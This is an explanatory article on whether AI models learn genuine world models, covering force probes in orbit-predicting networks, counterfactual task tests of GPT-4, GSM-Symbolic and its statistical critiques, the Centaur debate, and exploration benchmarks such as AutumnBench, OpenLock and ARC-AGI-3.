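where a is the acceleration. Take a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where gravity at that distance is also 1. It was at (0.980, −0.199) and 0.2 time units later is at (1, 0). A straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199), but its true next position is (0.980, 0.199). The difference is 0.040 towards the star, and dividing by 0.2² gives an acceleration of 1, as Newton's law requires. A network that sees only two positions has to supply this correction at every step.

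With 100 positions, a network can instead fit an ellipse and continue along it, which is more reliable when the positions are noisy. If every position is off by about 0.1, the noise level that worked best in training, the straight-line estimate is off by about 0.22 along each axis, more than five times the correction for gravity. Fitting an ellipse to 100 points averages out most of the noise. Liu and colleagues found that networks with longer windows predicted orbits better, so a researcher who chose networks by prediction accuracy alone would pick Kepler's approach.

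The same formula makes the 0.999 less surprising. Any network that predicts well from two positions has to produce the acceleration or something equivalent, and a linear probe can then find its components by subtraction. So the network probably uses the acceleration. But it could look up the right value in something like a table of accelerations by location, without having a compact inverse-square law. The experiment also can't show how force depends on mass, because the simulated star always had the same mass.

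Liu and colleagues did not fine-tune their networks to output forces, so it is unknown whether the short-window network would pass the original test. They speculate that only a network with the mechanism could handle situations very unlike its training. One could test this by giving the planet a push halfway through its orbit. Two observations later, a network that computes accelerations should predict the new path correctly, provided it has learned the accelerations there. A network that fits an ellipse to 100 positions would still be using mostly points from the old orbit.

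### The second reply: a test that damages the network

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) blame the fine-tuning, which changes the whole network and so may destroy the knowledge it is supposed to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment and compared several ways of extracting forces from the network, on systems whose properties lay outside the training range.

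| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 | 65% |
| Linear probe on the frozen network | 0.91 | 25% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 82% |

The gap between the second and last rows is large. For Jupiter, the fine-tuned network's correlation was about −0.9, as if the sun were pushing the planet away. Internò and colleagues found that fine-tuning had changed the weights in the deeper layers by about 10%, and that the activity there no longer looked much like the original. Speed and distance had become harder to read from that activity, while mass was unaffected. They describe this as erasure, which overstates the loss, since the correlations for speed and distance fell by only about 0.15.

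Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. In a separate experiment, networks had failed to learn to predict simulated supernovae. A frozen probe for energy correctly showed this failure, with an average error of 140%. Full fine-tuning reduced the error to 18%, because the networks learned the answer during the test.

Internò and colleagues think the orbit network lost information because the fine-tuning examples were too narrow, with every star having the same mass. The mass was the same throughout the test on our own solar system, which has only one sun, but in the test on 10,000 systems the stars ranged from half to five times the sun's mass. The fine-tuning in the repeat may also have been rougher than in the original. Its listed learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, was five times the rate Vafa and colleagues chose for the solar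 system. Vafa and colleagues also varied the amount of fine-tuning in Othello. Cutting it from 500 steps to 10 raised the transformer's R-IB from 0.71 to 0.78 but lowered its D-IB from 0.63 to 0.59. If fine-tuning were destroying good knowledge of the board, both scores should have been higher after only 10 steps.

The frozen network also falls well short of encoding Newton's law. A correlation of 0.91 accounts for at most 83% of the variation in the force, and the researchers inflated that figure by choosing which layer to probe based on its results on the test systems. For Venus, the correlation was only about 0.4. Their best formula for the probe's output was 0.1/r² plus a sine term, with neither mass multiplying the inverse-square part. In two simpler formulas on their list, gravity gets stronger as a planet moves away from the star, at least at first.

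Still, a linear probe recovered forces much better from the frozen network than from the raw positions, so the network had already computed much of the conversion from positions to forces. This also counts against the claim by Liu and colleagues that a poor spatial map at the input rules out any representation of force, since the network seems to have recovered a good deal of information about distance by its tenth layer.

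### Does the network use what it encodes?

Vafa and colleagues noted in their original paper that several descriptions of the state may be readable from the same activity, and that a linear probe can't show which one the network uses.

In *The Objective Decides*, Liao and Cao (2026) show that a network can encode a quantity without using it. They trained a network to predict a pendulum's next state and found that a linear probe could read the pendulum's energy perfectly from the network's activity. They then replaced the part of the activity that encoded energy with the value from a pendulum with a different energy. If the network had been using that value, its prediction should have changed to match, but the prediction barely changed. The same was true of energy in a system with inverse-square gravity.

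That is weaker evidence about force than about energy. The next position depends on the acceleration, but it can be worked out from the current position and velocity without calculating energy. So a network has more reason to use force than energy, though one that fits ellipses needs neither. Liao and Cao also compared twelve networks on a task with a misleading shortcut. A probe could read the relevant quantity perfectly from all twelve, yet six failed when the shortcut stopped working, and the overwriting test identified which six.

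Finding the information with a probe tells us less if an untrained network would give the same result. *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (2026) found that four of six networks with random weights passed the threshold it had previously used for a probe. Internò and colleagues compared their orbit probe with the raw positions, but they do not list an untrained network among their controls.

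Overwriting the force encoded in the orbit network would be a more direct test than any in the three papers. If the network uses that force to predict orbits, doubling it should make the predicted path bend about twice as much. If the path stayed the same, the information that Internò and colleagues found would be a by-product that the network doesn't use to make its predictions.

### Where the three papers leave the question

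A network can predict orbits extremely well without having the law of gravity in a form it can apply to a new question. The clearest examples are the long-window networks, which predicted best but represented ellipses more precisely than forces. The results of all three papers are also consistent with the orbit network having partial information about force, more than its answers after fine-tuning suggested. None of the papers shows a network that has the whole law, including the masses.

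The researchers disagree partly because they are measuring different things. Vafa and colleagues define a foundation model, a network trained broadly so that others can adapt it, as something that learns from new data. By that definition, damage during fine-tuning is part of the result, because a network that is damaged by training on forces is a poor basis for learning about them. Internò and colleagues want to know what the network contained before fine-tuning, so they treat the damage as measurement error. Vafa and colleagues do not appear to have published a response to either reply.

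The most relevant later experiment suggests that a model's earlier training affects the result even when fine-tuning is still the test. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained similar transformers, again with 7,000 bins, and fine-tuned each on 25 force examples per orbit. They scored direction by the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true forces, which is 1 for a perfect match. The ordinary network averaged 0.34. Another version, which received each planet's position relative to its star and was trained to predict how its own internal activity would change as the planet moved, averaged 0.54, although its earlier training had included no forces. When they doubled the star's mass without further fine-tuning, the scores fell to 0.27 and 0.41 respectively.

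So fine-tuning doesn't erase every difference between networks, and the benefits of better training can remain afterward. But these figures come from a single training run of each network, and the better one was still far from Newton's law. Its cosine of 0.54 corresponds to an angle of about 57 degrees from the correct direction, which was always toward the star.

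## Do language models reason or recite when a familiar task is altered?

Researchers had to retrain the orbit networks before they could test them on forces, and the retraining may have damaged what they wanted to measure. Testers can mostly avoid this problem with language models, because they can describe an altered task in words without retraining the model. Wu, Qiu and colleagues did this with 11 familiar tasks in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, did worse on the altered version of every task.

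### Adding in base 9 and counting from 1

Wu and colleagues describe a task as a function that turns an input into an answer under certain assumptions. In ordinary addition, 27 + 35 is an input, and base 10 is an assumption so familiar that people rarely mention it. The tester changes the assumption and keeps everything else the same.

In base 9, 27 + 35 = 63. The last digits, 7 and 5, add up to twelve, which is one nine and three ones. The answer therefore ends in 3, and the 1 carries to the next column, where 2 + 3 + 1 = 6. Someone who slips back into base 10 will answer 62, and someone who forgets to carry will answer 53.

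Wu and colleagues tested 1,000 two-digit sums in each base and, for the altered bases, chose only sums whose answers differ from the base-10 ones. A model that ignored the stated base and added in base 10 would therefore score zero. When GPT-4 answered directly, it got 100% right in base 10 and 23% in base 9. When the prompt told it to think step by step, it got 98% in base 10 and 39% in base 9. Carrying can't explain the gap. All the chosen base-9 sums require it and only some of the base-10 sums do, but GPT-4 got every base-10 sum with carrying right when it answered directly.

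GPT-4 might have failed because it didn't understand base 9. To find out, Wu and colleagues introduced a comprehension check, which for addition asks what number comes next (after 18 in base 9 comes 20, not 19). GPT-4 answered 90% of these questions correctly. Half of the 200 questions were about numbers ending in 0, and the number after 20 is 21 in any of these bases, so a model that ignored the instruction would still get 50%. But GPT-4 must have got at least 80 of the 100 harder questions right, so it usually knew when to carry in base 9 and still failed at most of the sums. Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, scored 47.5% on the check and almost nothing on the sums, so its failure is poor evidence about its ability to add.

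Python numbers the items in a list from 0. For the programming tasks, Wu and colleagues invented ThonPy, a language that is identical except that it counts from 1. The comprehension check used simple lookups, such as finding item 4 of "qrstu", which is "u" in Python and "t" in ThonPy. In the main task, GPT-4 had to work out what a whole program would output. For example, a program that adds up the items in even-numbered positions in the list 10, 20, 30, 40 gives 40 in Python, from positions 0 and 2, but 60 in ThonPy, from positions 2 and 4. Subtracting 1 from every number in square brackets doesn't always convert ThonPy back to Python, because Python also uses square brackets for dictionaries, which find an entry by its label instead of its position.

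GPT-4 gave the right output for 74% of the Python cases and 25% of the ThonPy ones, although it passed 91% of the simple lookups. When it had to write programs from descriptions, its success rate fell from 83% in Python to 41% in ThonPy on the 53 problems where the standard Python solution would fail in ThonPy. The published averages imply that it fell from about 90% to 81% on the other 111 problems, where the standard solution would still work. If GPT-4 had recited its usual programs, its score on these would not have changed, so it was evidently responding to the new rule but making mistakes in applying it.

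### Scores on all 11 tasks

This table gives GPT-4's scores with step-by-step prompting, except for writing programs, which Wu and colleagues tested only without it. Where they tried several alterations of the same kind, the score is the average across them.

| Task and alteration | Usual version | Altered version | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding, in base 9 | 98% | 39% | 90% |
| Running programs, counting from 1 | 74% | 25% | 91% |
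| Writing programs, counting from 1 | 83% | 41% | same check |
| Finding the subject and verb, in a new word order | 76% | 69% | 97% |
| Logical deduction, from false premises | 99% | 83% | 97% |
| Locating objects in a room, with the compass rotated | 98% | 15% | 100% |
| Drawing an object with code, flipped or rotated | 86% | 50% | 91% |
| Fingering guitar chords, with strings retuned | 43% | 17% | 100% |
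| Recalling notes of a melody, in another key | 64% | 45% | 94% |
| Judging chess openings, with knights and bishops swapped | 88% | 54% | 100% |
| Completing a set in the card game SET, with one rule changed | 100% | 61% | 96% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have some general ability, because they usually scored above chance on the altered tasks, but also rely on routines that only work under the usual conditions. On two tasks, however, GPT-4 did no better, or barely better, than guessing, which would get about 17% on the rotated compass and 50% on the chess openings. In the chess task, it correctly stated where the knights and bishops started but could hardly tell which moves were then legal.

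The best evidence that familiarity matters comes from two other changes to the compass. GPT-4 located the objects correctly in 71% of rooms when north and south were swapped, but in only 23% when east and west were swapped. Although the two swaps are equally difficult geometrically, vertical coordinates increase upward in some graphics software and downward in others, so GPT-4 had probably trained on both vertical orientations. Similarly, it did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in base 9, even though base 9 is closer to base 10 than either.

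But GPT-4 did more than recite. Its score on base-9 addition rose from 39% to 88% when it was given 16 worked examples. There are more than 5,000 possible sums of two two-digit numbers in base 9, so it can't have copied most of the answers from the examples, which must have helped it apply a method. Wu and colleagues say that reasoning and reciting can coexist, and they found that models that did better on a usual task generally did better on its altered version too.

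Wu and colleagues also point out that the altered tasks and the originals aren't always equally hard. A musician may recall a melody in its usual key and then shift each note, which takes two steps instead of one. The altered logic task, however, may be easier than intended. If an altered premise is about headphones where the original was about dogs, a model could replace "headphones" with "dogs" and solve the familiar problem. This may be why GPT-4's score on logic fell so little.

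### Changing only the names and numbers

A milder change is to keep all the rules of a task and replace its details. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular collection of school mathematics problems, into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times and gave the resulting 5,000 questions to 25 models. Most models scored lower on these questions than on the originals. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models had trained on some of the original questions and imitate familiar solutions instead of reasoning logically.

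Statistical criticism soon weakened this conclusion. A score on only 100 original questions is imprecise. If a model has an 88% chance of answering each question correctly, the standard error of its score is

√(0.88 × 0.12 / 100) ≈ 3.2 percentage points,

so its score could easily be six points too high or too low. Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, scored 88.0% on the originals and 82.1% on the variants, which is within that margin. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* found no significant difference for 21 of the 25 models. Three did significantly worse on the variants and one did better.

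A test with 100 originals can easily miss a real drop of a few points, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the scores stayed the same. The ICLR Blogposts analysis found weak evidence of a general decline when it compared several models together. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the models with a method that accounts for each template's difficulty. They found significant changes in eight, including Phi-3.5-mini.

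Długosz and colleagues also found that the variants contain larger numbers than the originals. In one template, the original question involved 62 toys and the variants involved between 100 and 500. Small models make more mistakes with larger numbers even when they choose the right operations. After accounting for number size, the change in scores remained significant in only four of the eight models. When the models wrote a short program and a computer did the arithmetic, larger numbers no longer lowered the scores. Much of the reported drop therefore seems to come from chance and arithmetic errors, though a few models probably did depend on questions they had seen before.

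### Five small kiwis

*GSM-Symbolic* also tested models on questions with an added clause that shouldn't affect the answer. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Adding such clauses lowered one model's score by more than 65%, and GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. The statistical criticism doesn't apply here, since all 25 models did significantly worse with these clauses in an analysis published in ICLR Blogposts.

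*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) offers a different explanation: many of the added clauses aren't clearly irrelevant. It reports a March 2026 version of the test, run on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, where most of the original researchers worked, hadn't released its questions with added clauses, so a language model wrote 945 new ones. On the full set, accuracy fell about as much as in 2024. A second language model then removed every question whose added clause a sensible reader might take into account, such as a remark that three of a basketball player's shots had later been reclassified as two-pointers. On the 117 remaining questions, accuracy fell by zero to two points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no drop.

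GPT-4o is the most informative of the three because Mirzadeh and colleagues had tested the same version. Its improvement can't be due to progress in AI, so the choice of clauses must matter a great deal. But the filtering may also have made the test too easy, because the language model that judged which clauses were ambiguous may have removed the ones that mislead language models. The kiwi question isn't really ambiguous, since a small kiwi is still a kiwi. A second judge kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, so the two often disagreed, although the drop disappeared with either selection. A good next step would be to have people answer the same questions, because if they also subtract the small kiwis, the fault lies with the question.

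### Does Centaur read its instructions?

The dispute over Centaur concerns a model meant to behave like a person, including making mistakes. Binz, Akata and colleagues (*Centaur*, 2024) fine-tuned the language model Llama on people's choices in 160 psychology experiments. Given a description of an experiment and a record of what a participant has done so far, Centaur predicts the participant's next choice. It often predicts better than psychologists' specialised models for particular experiments, and it also works for participants and tasks outside its training data.

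In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested whether Centaur uses the task description. In one experiment, participants decided whether to plant trees in two gardens and learned from the points they received which trees grow well in which garden. Liu and Ding kept the record of trees, choices and points but replaced the instructions with a command to always output the letter J. They did the same with three other experiments, all chosen because Centaur had predicted them especially well.

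Liu and Ding measured the probability that Centaur gave to the key each participant pressed. The penalty for each choice is −ln p, where p is that probability, so a probability of 0.7 gives a penalty of 0.36 and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. If Centaur had followed the new instruction to choose J, it would have predicted J every time and received a large penalty whenever a participant pressed another key. But it still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models in all four experiments. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on statistical cues.

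This result doesn't quite support that conclusion. Centaur is meant to predict what people did, and the record showed that they had not been pressing J every time. Someone who understood the order to press J every time could reasonably ignore it when predicting their choices. The record of trees and points also contains enough information to work out much of the original task. Centaur predicted significantly better with the true instructions than with the false ones, so the instructions did make a difference.

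In another test, whose result is harder to explain away, Liu and Ding removed everything except the list of keys that the participant had pressed, and Centaur still beat the specialised models in two of the four experiments. Nobody could understand the garden task from a list of letters, so some of Centaur's success must come from patterns in the choices themselves, such as a tendency to repeat the previous choice.

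In Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, an outside researcher named Burr says that the Centaur programme "is not refuted", since Liu and Ding tested only four tasks, but that they have shifted the burden of proof. The article also points out that Liu and Ding didn't address Centaur's success in new situations. A fairer test would change the instructions in a way that changes people's choices, such as telling them that the lowest score wins. Researchers could then run the experiment with each set of instructions and see whether Centaur's predictions shift as people's choices do.

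Some criticisms of Centaur would apply even if it passed that test and followed every instruction perfectly, because they concern whether it explains the human mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for how people think and would probably fit any data with enough regularity. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that matching people's outputs doesn't show that a system thinks as they do.

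### How reliable are the models of late 2026?

GPT-4's scores from 2023 are a poor guide to current models. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants that change details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. But their average fell to 86% when a family counted as correct only if the model answered all four questions correctly on each of four tries.

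To estimate this stricter score, Kelly and colleagues asked each question six times. If a model was right c times out of six, the probability that four tries picked at random from the six are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. A model that is right all six times gets 1. A single slip reduces this to 5/15, or one third, and a second slip reduces it to 1/15. The score for a family is the product of the four results, so one slip on one question costs the model two thirds of the credit for the whole family.

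The gap between 97% and 86% therefore exists partly because a model has more chances to fail in 16 tries than in one. If every try had an independent 97% chance of success, a model would get 16 in a row right only about 61% of the time. The real figure is much higher because the mistakes are concentrated in a few questions. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.9% of questions correctly at least once in four tries and 97.5% correctly all four times. Almost all of its failures came from questions it got wrong every time. Weaker models were less consistent, and across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got right on some tries and wrong on others.

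So the gap mostly measures how often a model that can solve one version of an easy problem fails on another version or another try, not how much worse models do when a task is unfamiliar. The original questions were newly written too, and they were about as hard for the models as the variants. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one of several slightly older models had got wrong, so the scores don't show how often models fail at easy questions in general.

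People also make mistakes on these questions. Individual volunteers got 90.8% of the original questions right, which is less than the best models. If a person had that chance on each question independently, they would get all four questions in a family right only 68% of the time, even with one try at each. Kelly and colleagues attribute all the volunteers' mistakes on these questions to human error rather than unclear wording. An occasional mistake is therefore weak evidence that a person or a model doesn't understand a problem.

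About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading a picture, such as miscounting partly overlapping objects. In 8%, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle and missed the detail that had changed, or accepted a false premise. This is the kind of recitation that Wu and colleagues were looking for, and it still happens, but in less than 1% of all answers. Most of the questions contain neither an altered puzzle nor a false premise, so this figure doesn't measure how often models fail when one is present. The percentages are approximate because a language model sorted the mistakes into categories.

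The best current models are very reliable when the rules are in the text. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3%, even by the strict measure, on the group of questions on mathematics and following procedures, which includes manipulating symbols by a stated rule. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its score on this group fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, while its score on pictures fell by only three points. Models that simply recalled the answers would need the extra reasoning less.

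Wu and colleagues replaced one rule of a familiar task and compared scores on the two versions. Neither this exam nor the new version of the kiwi test does this, and only two of the exam's 136 families are about causes and hypothetical situations. The 2026 results make it unlikely that the best models would do as badly in base 9 as GPT-4 did, but they don't measure how much altering a rule still lowers scores.

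AI systems now also solve open problems in mathematics, and a model can't have recited a solution that nobody had found. Kelly and colleagues mention formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a machine-checked result on the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns prime numbers. But this work relies on the usual rules of mathematics, so it doesn't test whether a model can set aside a familiar assumption when asked to.

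## What changes if the system may explore the new environment first?

GPT-4 was given the rule change in its prompt, which specified addition in base 9. Outside such tests, people and machines often have to discover a change themselves. If a program that times falling balls isn't told that they are now falling on the Moon, its first prediction will be wrong even if it uses the law of free fall, because it has no evidence yet that gravity is weaker. Its second prediction reveals more, because by then it has timed a fall there.

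A system can cope with a change at once only if it knows what has changed and has a model that can use that information. Learning a changed world quickly is a different ability, which requires the system to notice that something is wrong, find out what, and revise the right part of its model. When nobody announces the change, it is fairer to measure how quickly the system learns, because no test-taker could justify the right answer on the first try. But a system that has to explore can also fail because it explores badly, forgets what it found or misreads what it sees.

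### Measuring how fast a system adapts

The simplest measure is the number of actions or observations a system needs before it performs well. A learning curve gives more detail, because it shows the error on each attempt after the change. If eₙ is the error on attempt n and e is the level at which the errors settle, the total cost of adapting is

C = Σ (eₙ − e).

Suppose the program sees ten lunar drops, each from a different height near one metre. If it uses the law, it is wrong by 0.66 seconds on the first drop, calculates the new g, and makes no more errors, so C is 0.66. If it uses the table, it is wrong at every height it hasn't remeasured, and C is about ten times as large. The tester also has to report e itself, because a system can adapt quickly but incompletely, as the volunteers who punched constant-speed balls did.

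One lunar drop is also enough to repair the fitted rule, so its curve is identical to the law's. A system with the law can still be distinguished from one with only the repaired rule by asking each to predict a pendulum's swing. A one-metre pendulum takes 4.94 seconds to swing back and forth on the Moon, compared with 2.01 on Earth. The system with the law can predict the lunar time from the single drop, while the other has to watch a pendulum on the Moon first.

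Testers can also return the system to the old environment and see how much it has to relearn. Astronauts' grip recovered quickly after they landed, so adapting to orbit had not erased their old skill. A table overwritten with lunar times would need ten more measurements on Earth. None of the three benchmarks below includes such a return. They also do not change the models' weights, whereas researchers fine-tuned the orbit networks to probe them. Whatever a model learns during a benchmark session is therefore in its record of that session.

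### Exploring a grid world before the test

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a two-phase method called WorldTest. In the first phase, the agent explores an environment with no goal or reward. It can reset the environment at any time and decides when to move on. It knows what type of task is coming but not the details. In the second phase, it gets a scored task.

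Their benchmark, AutumnBench, has 43 small grid worlds, including simulations of growing plants and a version of the game Nim. Each world comes with three tasks, which makes 129 in all:

- **Hidden frame:** the agent watches a recording with parts of the grid covered and chooses the missing piece of the last frame from six options.
- **Planning:** it has to bring part of the grid into a target arrangement, without resets.
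- **Change detection:** it plays a version in which one rule changes at some point, and has to name the first frame that the old rules could not have produced.

Of the three, only change detection is clearly a perturbation test, because it alters the rules. The other two test whether the agent learned the original world well enough to answer a new kind of question about it.

| Model | Overall | Hidden frame | Planning | Change detection |
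|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.9% | 44.2% | 55.8% | 19.8% |
| o3 | 27.5% | 27.9% | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 25.6% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.9% | 25.6% | 14.0% | 20.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.4% | 25.6% | 20.9% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3 235B | 15.7% | 19.5% | 20.9% | 7.7% |

Opus 4.6, the newest of these models, did much better than o3 on the first two tasks but no better at detecting changes. Even a score of 20% on change detection is weak evidence that a model noticed anything, because the scoring formula gives about 0.2 points to an answer that comes far too late. A player making random moves triggers the change within 1,000 steps about 80% of the time, so it would average at least 16% by always naming the last frame.

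The human score was 90.2%. Warrier and colleagues recruited 517 people online, collected 20 attempts at each problem, and took the 80th percentile of the 20 scores because some participants made little effort. On a problem marked right or wrong, this gives full marks if at least five of the 20 people succeed. If everyone had a 40% chance of solving each of these problems, the human score on them would still be about 95%. Each model had only one attempt. The 90.2% therefore doesn't establish that the average participant did better than Opus 4.6.

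The differences in how people and models explored don't depend on that percentile. Resets and idle turns each made up about 12.5% of the distinct actions people took, while the two together made up less than 7% for every model in the original study. Claude 4 Sonnet never reset in 31 of the 43 worlds. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done. On a scale where 1 means an identical sequence of moves, the overlap averaged 0.64 for people and 0.19 to 0.36 for the models. Warrier and colleagues suggest that people were testing hypotheses by replaying a sequence with one small variation, which is close to an intervention in the strict sense. They accept that only a further experiment could show whether resetting causes better learning.

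An idle turn can reveal which changes happen without the system's input. In one world, the grid contained a single blue cell. Claude 4 Sonnet pressed the arrow keys, watched the cell move, and concluded in its notes that the left key moved it right while the other three keys moved it left. In the test phase, the cell moved even when nobody pressed a key. Some of the movements that Claude had attributed to the keys had probably happened independently of them, and a few idle turns during exploration would have exposed the mistake. Warrier and colleagues also found that models often kept to the rules they had inferred even after recognising that the test contradicted them.

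### A lock with seven levers

*Grounding Before Generalizing* (Xiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on OpenLock, a simulated door with seven levers. In each attempt, the agent pushes two levers and then tries the door. Three combinations open it, and the agent has 30 attempts to find all three. In the common-cause version, one lever releases three others, and any of those releases the door. In the common-effect version, any of three levers releases a fourth, which releases the door.

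There are 42 possible sequences of two different levers. Someone who tried them in random order without repeating any would have only about a 35% chance of finding all three solutions in time. In a 2018 experiment with 80 people, 65% succeeded, and the rate was the same for both versions. The table gives the models' success rates, with common cause first and common effect second.

| Model | Text only | Images only | Text and images |
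|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% / 67% | 39% / 10% | 67% / 50% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 68% / 87% | 45% / 65% | 87% / 93% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 97% / 86% | not tested | not tested |

With text alone, every model did at least as well as people on both versions. Gemini averaged about 9 attempts and people about 21. GPT-5.2 did much worse with images, even when it also had the full text, but Gemini still solved every lock with only slightly more attempts. These results therefore don't show that images generally interfere with models' causal reasoning.

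Xiang and colleagues think the differences between the two versions show that models rely on biased heuristics instead of abstract causal knowledge. GPT-5.2's results may have a simpler explanation. An agent that finds a first lever that moves, then tries every second lever with it, finds all three common-cause solutions in one sweep but needs three sweeps for the common-effect lock. This search strategy is poor for the common-effect lock, but an agent could use it and still understand how both locks work. Claude's results favor the common-effect lock and would need another explanation.

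To test transfer, Xiang and colleagues told each model the three solutions to an earlier lock with the same causal structure but a different layout. People who had worked on an earlier lock needed 33% fewer attempts on the next one. Gemini, the only model with a statistically significant improvement, needed 19% fewer. People also found their first solution sooner, after 5.0 attempts instead of 9.0, but no model found its first solution significantly sooner. The researchers conclude that people carry an abstract causal structure into a new situation, while models have to find one solution before they can use prior information.

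The comparison is uneven, because the people had worked on an earlier lock and the models had only read about one. Practice with the controls could have helped people find the first solution even if they had learned nothing about causal structure. Gemini also had less room to improve, since it needed only 4.8 attempts to find its first solution without any help. After it found that solution, information about the earlier lock reduced the average number of attempts it needed to find the second from 3.30 to 1.13. The minimum is 1, so Gemini could work out almost immediately which levers to try next.

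### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) is a set of 135 games that an agent has to learn by playing. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a few possible actions, but nobody tells it the rules or the goal. Later levels combine what earlier ones introduced. The designers treated two games as probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions. Stored responses from one game are therefore of little use in another. Because there is no default task, ARC-AGI-3 measures how fast a system learns a new world, not how well it revises what it knows about an old one.

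The score for a level is (h/a)², where a is the number of actions the agent took and h is the human baseline, with a cap on credit for very fast play. If the human baseline is 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 gets 25% and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, an agent that completes only the first three can get at most (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. Thinking doesn't count as an action, so an agent that can work out the consequences of a move without making it has a large advantage.

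Ten members of the public tried each game, and the baseline for a level is roughly the median performance of those who completed it. When the foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two of the ten finished each game, but a typical person would not finish all of them.

At the launch in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.78%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 100.00% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, all in November. In one run reported by R&D World, the earlier GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of the levels it completed and used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. The strongest models now learn these games faster than the people who set the baseline. People don't adapt quickly to every new environment either. After two weeks in orbit, astronauts still mistimed their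 movements when they caught a ball.

Smaller models remain far behind. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored only 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3, compared with 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2, an older set of puzzles in which the test-taker infers a rule from examples. It can evidently infer many rules when someone else has chosen the evidence, but the ARC-AGI-3 games also require it to collect the evidence, remember it and act efficiently.

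### How much of the score is memory, perception or exploration?

A low score on such a test could come from any of these other demands, and the evidence is particularly clear for memory. The standard software for connecting a model to the games lets GPT-6 Astra carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% this way and 99.9% with an adapter that also preserved its internal reasoning between moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that two similar settings had already tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) notes that GPT-6.2's perfect score also depended on an adapter. A person who lost every unwritten thought after each move would play worse too. Remembering evidence is part of learning, but a tester who wants to know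 whether a model can work out the rules should let it keep its reasoning.

The evidence that perceptual problems explain failure is less settled. Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of one game in different forms. The model failed after 200 to 300 actions when it received the grid as numbers, but needed only 12 to 24 to succeed when it received a picture. This was a single trial. On a harder level, the model succeeded once it received a description of the objects and the rules. Banwait takes this as evidence that the earlier failure was perceptual, but the description also supplied the rules that players are supposed to discover.

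The ARC Prize Foundation argues that perception is not the limiting factor, because Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game when researchers added software around it. But that software let the model run code on its record of the game, which may have helped it read the grid as well as reason about it. The OpenLock results are better evidence that the form of the input matters, because GPT-5.2 solved all of the common-cause locks from text but failed most of them from images.

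Poor exploration explains only part of the gap on AutumnBench. Claude 4 Sonnet triggered 82.5% of the worlds' conditional rules while exploring, yet scored 25.6%. Across the worlds, the share of rules a model triggered accounted for 8% to 16% of the variation in its scores, depending on the model. Most failures therefore happened after the model had triggered the relevant rules, although it may not have run the comparisons needed to make them clear.

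Even perfect knowledge of the rules isn't enough for a high score. Warrier and colleagues built an agent that could run each world's actual program, and it still did worse than the human aggregate on all three types of task. Its planning method searched only a limited number of moves ahead. So a low planning score can reflect weak planning even when the system's model of the world is correct.

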